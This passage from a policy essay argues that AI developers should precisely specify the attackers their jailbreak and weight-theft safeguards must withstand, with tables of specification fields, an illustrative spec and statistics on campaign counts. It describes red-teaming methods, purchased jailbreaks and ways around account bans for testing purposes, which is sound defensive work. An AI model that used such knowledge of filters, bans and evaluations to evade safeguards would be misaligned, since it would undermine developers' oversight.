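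How much a published definition would help attackers depends on the kind of attack. Jailbreakers can learn how strong a filter is by attacking it themselves or reading published test results. A stated bar adds little to this, especially since it is only a minimum, and a filter that meets a 40-hour bar might last 400 hours. People trying to steal model weights can't experiment so freely, so secrecy is more useful there, although an intelligence service would think of bribing an employee whether or not a framework mentioned it.

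Secrecy is also more useful for descriptions of the harm than for descriptions of the attacker. Anthropic shared its list of worrying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities only with selected bodies. That was sensible, because somebody planning a weapon could use the list to see where experts think a model's help would matter most. Reading that a safeguard should stop a biology graduate with $1,000 and 40 hours would tell them nothing as useful.

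If the details are sensitive, a developer could tell the public only that its security should stop criminal gangs, and tell an examiner what size, budget and inside help it assumes such a gang might have. The public would then have to trust someone else to judge whether the security standard is high enough, as it does with the secret parts of the nuclear threat definition.

A developer could also quietly change a private definition after a bad result. To prevent this, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the definition before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing a single word almost certainly produces a different code. The examiner could later recompute the code to confirm that she had the original text. The developer would need to add some random characters to the document first, because otherwise an outsider could compute the codes for "$10,000", "$20,000"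 and so on until one matched. A matching code would show that the developer hadn't changed the definition, but not that the definition was demanding enough.

Anthropic already has rules for redacting its risk reports. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. When there is an external review, the reviewer also says whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance and whether any matter to their disagreements with the company. The same rules would work for a confidential description of an attacker.

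### Building to the letter

A precise definition can also make safeguards worse. Suppose a developer defines a persistent attacker as someone who spends up to $1,000. Its engineers might work hard to stop every attack that costs less than that and ignore a well-known attack that costs $1,500. A conscientious team might have stopped that attack too if the definition had not included a number.

Karnofsky gives an example of how a formal standard can narrow a company's attention. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems. He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He also warns that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose.

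But the standard may have been too unclear rather than too precise. By Karnofsky's account, some people thought Anthropic was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought it wasn't trying to stop sophisticated insiders at all. He considers the first goal unrealistic in the time the company had, and thinks the company would probably have met the second even without the data limits. Anthropic therefore had to decide which attacker it meant before it could say whether the standard required those limits, its best-known new control. The ambiguity made it harder for the company to plan and for outsiders to check its claims.

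A developer can game a vague label too, by settling on a convenient meaning after the test. If it publishes a $1,000 limit on the attacker's budget, a critic can at least see that nobody had to test an attack costing $1,500 and argue that the limit is too low.

Developers can define the attacker and still make the definition harder to game. An exam board publishes the syllabus but not the questions, and a developer could likewise publish the attacker's skill, time and money while keeping the testers' techniques from its own engineers. It could also test the safeguard against a few attackers with resources well above the published limits. If a filter stops every attacker with the published budget of $1,000 but none with $1,500, the engineers probably designed it around that budget.

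A related worry is that real attackers don't fall into distinct budget classes. One dollar above a $10,000 cutoff doesn't make an attacker more dangerous, and attackers with more money aren't always more skilled. This is a good reason to specify both budget and skill and to test several kinds of attacker, but a weak reason to avoid numbers. Countries set a voting age of 18 because officials need a rule they can all apply in the same way, even though people's judgment doesn't suddenly improve at that age.

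### The price of a precise promise

Laws such as California's give developers a reason to avoid precise promises, and so does competition. If one company promises to stop four engineers with $300,000 and its rival promises to stop "sophisticated actors", only the first can easily be shown to have broken its promise, while the second may sound safer to a customer. If every promise had to be precise, developers might set only goals they were certain to meet. That would be a loss, because ambitious goals can push developers to build stronger safeguards, as Anthropic says its policy did.

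Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 looks like a case of this. In the executive summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, it replaced its more demanding standards with its recommendations to the industry, under which developers would make "a strong argument" that their models are safe.

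The reasons Anthropic gave have little to do with describing attackers precisely. It said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards without help from others. It didn't give legal exposure as a reason, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, almost a year before California's law took effect.

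There is better evidence that demanding promises distort a company's judgement. GovAI explains that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky says he felt great pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A vague threshold makes it easier to give in to such pressure, since the company can nearly always find a reading under which the model doesn't meet it.

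The standards that Anthropic gave up were also the vaguer ones. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. The ASL-3 security standard came with a list of seven groups of attackers, and Anthropic says that implementing ASL-3 was feasible. This suggests that Anthropic retreated more because its promise was hard to keep than because it was precise. But two cases aren't much evidence, and Anthropic had narrowed the insider part of ASL-3 just before applying it.

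One remark by Anthropic supports the worry about precision. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company can endorse a demanding goal for years without specifying the details. When it has to specify them, it learns what meeting the goal would require, and may be tempted to write an easier one.

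Anthropic's critics mostly object that it promised too much and then broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes Habryka, who calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for breaking promises. thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". That goes too far, since Anthropic still promises to maintain protections at least as strong as its present ones and to publish regular risk reports. GovAI first reacted negatively to the update but came to view it more favourably. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

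None of this criticism supports vague labels, because a promise can be both modest and precise. A developer could write that its safeguards should stop teams of up to five people with $50,000, and that it doesn't claim to stop intelligence agencies. That promise would be easier to keep than an undefined promise to stop "well-resourced" attackers, and customers would know which attackers the safeguards were meant to stop. The developer might look weak next to a rival that used a grander label, but that disadvantage would shrink if regulators required every company to describe attackers on the same scale.

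Specific goals can also motivate a company without binding it. One of Anthropic's current goals is to develop a red-teaming method that outperforms the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. Karnofsky expects such goals to push staff harder than the old, distant standards did, because they are more specific and realistic.

### Keeping a definition private or having none

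A company may have good reason to keep parts of a definition from the public, particularly those that would help a thief choose whom to bribe or a weapon-maker decide what to ask the model, but secrecy doesn't justify having no definition at all. The engineers who build the safeguards might also game the tests. That is a reason to hide the testers' methods from them, and perhaps the exact limits, but the testers still need to know which attacker to imitate.

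Uncertainty can justify leaving an attacker label undefined while a model is years away, but once the model is on the market, it is only a reason to make the definition provisional.

Legal exposure gives a company a reason not to define its attacker labels even privately, because investigators could use an internal definition as evidence. The people who rely on its safeguards don't share that reason unless precise promises become so risky that developers stop doing useful safety work, and there is little evidence of that so far. A regulator could lower the risk by treating a developer that promptly reports missing a precise target more leniently than one that never set a target.

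An outsider who can't see the definition can still ask the developer whether a written one existed before the test. If the developer says one existed but is confidential, an examiner can check that claim. If the developer says there was none, the outsider can ask how it decided whom to hire as attackers and when to let them stop.

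## What should a testable description of an attacker contain?

A developer that hires people to attack its safeguards has to tell them what to aim for, how long they have and what they may use. An adversary specification is a description of an attacker that is detailed enough to design such a test and judge its result. It records those choices before the test and explains which real attackers the testers represent. Governments and researchers have published guidance on parts of this, and most of the gaps concern the attacker.

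### What existing guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises advice that the institute issued in February 2025, together with a template of questions for developers. The institute suggests turning rules for users into requirements for safeguards. In its example, a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent "users" from carrying out such attacks. This requirement is easier for a tester to work with, but it has the same gap as OpenAI's robustness claim because it doesn't specify which users. The institute adds that it is "valuable" to include the threat actors being considered and any assumptions, but a developer could follow that suggestion by writing only "novices". The institute's advice also doesn't cover security against model theft.

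NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is more demanding. It asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile identifies an actor, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and how the model could help with each task. A criminal gang and a government might use the same ability to find software flaws in different ways, so they would need separate profiles. The latest version of these voluntary guidelines appears to be the second public draft, from January 2025. Werner (2024) still called the guide a draft in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, as updated in March 2026.

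When the developer later tests its safeguards, NIST recommends comparing the testers' expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant actor, and compensating for any shortfall. But NIST tells developers to record these details only for the testers, and asks them only to identify the actor. An auditor could therefore read that the testers had three weeks and $40,000 but have no figures for the actor to compare these with. NIST also sets no pass mark. It suggests a margin of safety, larger for severe or uncertain risks, but doesn't say how large. For theft of the model, it tells developers to consider the thieves' "level of sophistication".

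*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed description of an attacker. It sets out how an imaginary developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. The attacker is a novice working alone, with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to something a novice with this budget might pay.

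Clymer and colleagues also replace words such as "persistent" with a calculation. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each tester spends evading the safeguards. Someone who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day needs *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model. The developer adds the time spent evading safeguards, *E*(*r*), so the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with a protected one.

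For example, a novice who needs 60 answers and can use three a day would take 20 days. If the safeguards delay him by another 100 days, his chance of success after 120 days is what it would otherwise have been after 20. How much this reduces the risk depends on how many novices would keep going for 120 days, which experts have to estimate. The safeguards would stop nearly all novices if nearly all would give up after two months, but would mostly cause delay if half would carry on for a year.

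Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. Their definition of a novice doesn't mention skill at jailbreaking, so it can include a professional jailbreaker who never studied biology. They deal with this by recommending that the developer hire contractors whose skill at evading safeguards is an upper bound on novices' skill. Those contractors would have to be at least as good as the professional jailbreaker, which the developer might not realise from the word "novice". The definition also covers only individuals, so it is little help with a label such as "well-resourced team".

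### Who is attacking

An adversary specification needs an entry for every choice that two honest testers could otherwise make differently. For each entry, the right-hand column gives a mistake that omitting it would allow.

| Field | What to state | Mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Whether the attacker breaks the safeguards, uses the model to cause harm, or both | Biology students fail to jailbreak the model, and the developer concludes that biology students can't get its help |
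| Goal | What the attacker needs from the model | A tester reports a break after one forbidden fact, when the attacker needs a whole procedure |
| People | How many, and whether they work together | The developer cites a pass against individuals as a pass against teams |
| Skill | Training and experience in each relevant subject | The developer hires an expert virologist to attack a filter |
| Money | The budget, and what it has to cover | Testers don't buy a jailbreak that the attacker could afford |
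| Time | Hours of work, and the period they fall in | "Three months" means an hour each weekend to one tester and 500 hours to another |
| Access | Which products the attacker can use, and any inside help | Testers attack the public product while the filters are off somewhere else |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the safeguards at the start | Testers spend a week finding out what the developer has already published |
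| Tools | Software and AI models | Testers type by hand, and the attacker automates |
| Accounts and attempts | The most the attacker can use of each | The filter passes after 50 attempts and would have failed after 2,000 |
| Tolerance of detection | What would make the attacker stop | Testers give up after a ban that the attacker would have ignored |
| Exclusions | Whose success would not count against the claim | After a break, the developer decides that the attacker was out of scope |

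Some of these entries are easy to write. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) quotes Microsoft, which describes an expert as someone with PhD-level education in a related field and a medium-skilled actor as someone with, for example, a STEM education. Jailbreaking skill is shown by a record of successful jailbreaks rather than by a degree, so a specification could require that each tester has found a universal jailbreak in a leading model within the past two years.

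An older version of Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, specified that attackers had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise to begin with. The current wording omits the one-year limit. Without it, one tester could give participants two weeks, which Clymer and colleagues treat as the minimum for a serious attempt, and another could give them a year.

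The entry for access should cover every place where people can reach the model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, recommends that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model, because the safeguards may differ. With such a list, someone at Anthropic might have asked whether the filters were running on its contractors' platforms. For insiders, the entry must also specify who employs them and whether they have permission to read the weights or can only reach the machine, the two points Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about.

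Tolerance of detection is harder to imitate, since a tester who keeps getting banned spends less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving testers' accounts open, telling them when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester finds a jailbreak after 20 working days but would have been banned 16 times, and each new account takes two days to set up, the developer would record 52 days. The safeguards would then hold against an attacker specified as having 50 days, but would have failed without the bans.

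The specification also needs a rule for combining its entries. If it covers teams of up to eight people with $500,000, a team of nine with $50,000 falls outside it, although that team is probably weaker. A better rule would cover any attack that took no more money and no more hours of work than the specification allows, however many people took part.

### What counts as holding

Besides describing the attacker, the developer has to define a successful attack. Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the one the model would give without safeguards. A developer could count an attack as successful if it reaches a minimum score on a minimum share of questions.

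The description should also include what happens when a tester submits a wrong answer. In the safety case, testers can keep submitting until they get a high enough score. This makes the test harder for the safeguards to pass, because a real novice might act on a wrong answer and lose weeks before noticing.

The description should also set a limit on the share of attackers who may succeed. If five teams that fit the description attack the model each year, and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 41%. At a 1% success rate, it is about 5%. A developer that sets this limit without estimating the number of attackers doesn't know how much risk it is accepting. The developer also has to choose how confident it wants to be that the true rate is below the limit, because a weak safeguard can survive a few attacks by luck.

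The rules for choosing proxy attackers should cover motives as well as skill. The hypothetical developer in the safety case pays its contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and drops those who do much worse than the others. It also hires nobody who owns shares in the company, because a shareholder might not try very hard to find a jailbreak that would delay a launch.

Finally, the specification needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner, such as a published universal jailbreak, weaker filters, or a new AI model that makes attackers much more capable. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could work out how quickly it must react, by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices still need time to carry out their plans.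 The developer's promise to fix such problems within a month is fast enough in that case, but would be too slow for a harm that takes a few days.

### Anthropic's recommendation, rewritten

Anthropic recommends that, for models that cross its novel-weapons threshold, even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". A specification has to say who these actors are. Of the two possible readings, Anthropic more likely means the stronger attacker, closer to a state. The version below instead uses the smaller one, the program in Anthropic's footnote with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, because a company can hire people to imitate it.

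Every number marked † is invented for illustration. The last column shows which entries the developer could publish and which details belong in a confidential annex.

| Field | Specification | Public or annex |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A team that breaks the safeguards and uses the answers itself | Public |
| Goal | To develop a new biological weapon, with the model replacing a specialist the team can't recruit | Public; the test questions in the annex |
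| People | 8† who work together | Public |
| Skill | 5† who have each found a universal jailbreak in a leading model in the past 2† years, and 3† with a recent PhD in a relevant part of biology | Public; the parts of biology in the annex |
| Money | $500,000† for getting past the safeguards, including wages, out of $5 million† for the whole program | Public |
| Time | 10† weeks, at 40† hours a week each | Public |
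| Access | The public chat product and programming interface, with no help from employees, contractors or partners | Public |
| Knowledge | Everything public on the day the attack starts | Public |
| Tools | The team's own software, and any AI model that the public can buy or download that day | Public |
| Accounts and attempts | 200† accounts and 500,000† attempts | Public; what triggers a ban in the annex |
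| Tolerance of detection | Ignores bans, but stops if the developer learns a member's real name | Public |
| Exclusions | Attacks that use more money or hours than this, state agencies, insiders, and anyone with stolen weights | Public |
| Success | One method gets answers at least 80%† as helpful as the unprotected model's on 32† of 40† questions, and works for 14† days | Public; the scoring guide in the annex |
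| Tolerated success rate | Under 10%† of campaigns | Public |
| Confidence | 95%† | Public |
| Proxy attackers | Separate teams that match the entries for people and skill, earn a bonus for success and have no stake in the company | Public; their names in the annex |
| Revision | After 6† months, or sooner if someone publishes a universal jailbreak or the developer weakens a filter | Public |

A campaign is one team's whole attempt, from first day to last. The description replaces "reliably" with a share of the questions, a level of helpfulness and a number of days, and it replaces "unlikely" with a percentage. Anyone who thinks 14 days is too long can propose another number.

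This description covers the four engineers with $300,000 from the first section, who were hard to classify as "well-resourced". If they broke the safeguards within the allowed hours, the break would count against the developer. The claim would not cover a criminal group that spent $3 million on the attack, and the public would know that in advance.

The table covers only jailbreaking, but Anthropic's sentence also includes harm through stolen or modified weights. Those threats need a separate specification that describes burglars, network intruders and perhaps a partner's staff instead of jailbreakers.

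### How many campaigns?

Suppose the true share of such teams that would succeed is *p*, and that the developer runs *n* independent campaigns. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 10%, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A developer that sees 30 failures can therefore reject a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

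| Campaigns, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If every campaign fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attackers' success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of campaigns. Even if ten teams of excellent jailbreakers all fail, that result is compatible with a quarter of such teams succeeding.

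If one of the 30 teams succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 15% and the safeguard fails the test. Even a good safeguard that only 2% of teams could beat would fail this test 45% of the time. The developer could instead plan 46 campaigns and allow one success, which keeps the upper limit at 10% and lowers that safeguard's chance of failing to about 23%. The developer has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding 16 campaigns only after seeing a success would give the safeguard a second chance to pass.

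Repeating the whole test creates a similar problem. After a team breaks the filter, the developer will want to repair it and restart the test. If the developer does this with ten versions, and 10% of teams can defeat each one, the chance that at least one version survives 30 campaigns is about 35%, even though none meets the bar. The developer should therefore report every round of testing, including abandoned ones.

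The campaigns must also be independent. If three teams run ten campaigns each, the results are good evidence about those three teams but much weaker evidence about others. Thirty teams that all start with the same jailbreaking guide are likely to all succeed or all fail. Patches can also make the campaigns dependent, because a patch made in response to the fourth team's attack protects the model from the fifth team's. The developer could avoid this by giving each team its own copy of the system and patching that copy only in response to that team's attacks.

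Automated attackers make it easy to run many trials, but 300 runs of one program can only bound that program's success rate and don't replace attempts by 300 teams of people with different ideas.

### What the test would cost

Again using invented figures, eight people at $5,000 a week each for 10 weeks cost $400,000. Another $100,000 for accounts, computing and purchased jailbreaks brings each campaign to $500,000, the same as the attacker's budget. Thirty campaigns cost $15 million and need 150 proven jailbreakers. A 1% limit would require 299 campaigns, about $150 million and nearly 1,500 proven jailbreakers, and there may not be that many in the world.

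A large AI company could pay for the smaller test, though perhaps not every six months. Testing a bad safeguard would rarely cost the full amount, because the company could stop at the first break. Testing the stronger reading of Anthropic's sentence would be impractical. Each of RAND's OC4 operations has 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, so 30 campaigns would need 3,000 people and cost up to $300 million.

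Some ways of reducing the testing work are fairly safe. Testing account bans separately, as described above, keeps testers from spending their weeks opening new accounts. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that when a tester has a rare success and finds a jailbreak, the developer should make several variations of it, give them to different testers, and see how well its patches stop them. The developer could then learn whether jailbreaks tend to last 14 days without waiting for many teams to find their own.

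### When weaker testers are enough

A developer that specifies an attacker it can't afford to hire, such as eight people with $500,000, can test its safeguards with a weaker one, such as three people with $20,000. If the weaker team fails, the developer still needs a reason to think that the specified team would also have failed.

One reason could be that the testers had help that no attacker would get. NIST suggests making up for a gap by giving testers more access to the model or splitting a hard task into parts. A developer could, for instance, show testers the filter's score for every prompt, so they can see which changes bring them closer to getting through. But unless the developer measured how much this help makes up for the gap, it would be guessing. It could test whether small teams with the scores break an older filter about as quickly as full-strength teams did. If they do, using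 small teams on the new filter is defensible, as long as the two filters work in similar ways.

A trend in the test results could be another reason. Suppose testers have got useful answers to 2 of the 40 questions after two weeks, 5 after four weeks and 9 after six. If they are working through the questions one at a time, it is reasonable to forecast that they would reach about 17 after ten weeks, far short of the 32 that count as success. That forecast isn't reasonable if they might find a universal jailbreak, which could take the total from 9 to 40 in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues use extrapolated curves in their safety case, but because extrapolation is so difficult, they recommend continuous testing after release, for instance through a bug bounty.

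Extrapolation is weakest when no tester has succeeded. If testers with budgets of $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000 all fail, the developer can't tell from those results whether the safeguards would fail at $60,000 or at $6 million. The developer should then claim only that the safeguards withstood testers with up to $50,000, and describe any claim about larger budgets as expert opinion.

### The public summary and the confidential annex

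Most of the specification above can be public. The annex is for details that would save an attacker work, such as the 40 questions or the number of suspicious requests that triggers a ban. A specification for weight theft would need a longer annex, covering the sites that hold the weights and the job titles of people who can copy them.

Official guidance broadly supports this split. NIST encourages developers to share threat profiles with other companies and the public, except where they contain classified or highly sensitive information. The AI Security Institute sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise the full justification for a safeguard and in publishing a redacted version.

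The annex may add detail to the public summary, but it must not add exclusions. Suppose the summary promises protection against teams of eight with $500,000, and the annex excludes anyone who has worked for an AI company. The public would think the safeguards had passed a harder test than they had. Similarly, if the summary refers to biological weapons in general and all 40 questions concern one bacterium, the developer has tested a much narrower claim than the one it published.

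An examiner with access to both documents could check for this with the sorting exercise suggested earlier for the EU's AI Office. One colleague would sort the invented attackers using only the public summary, and another would use both the summary and the annex. If the annex changes any answers, the developer should correct the summary before the test starts.
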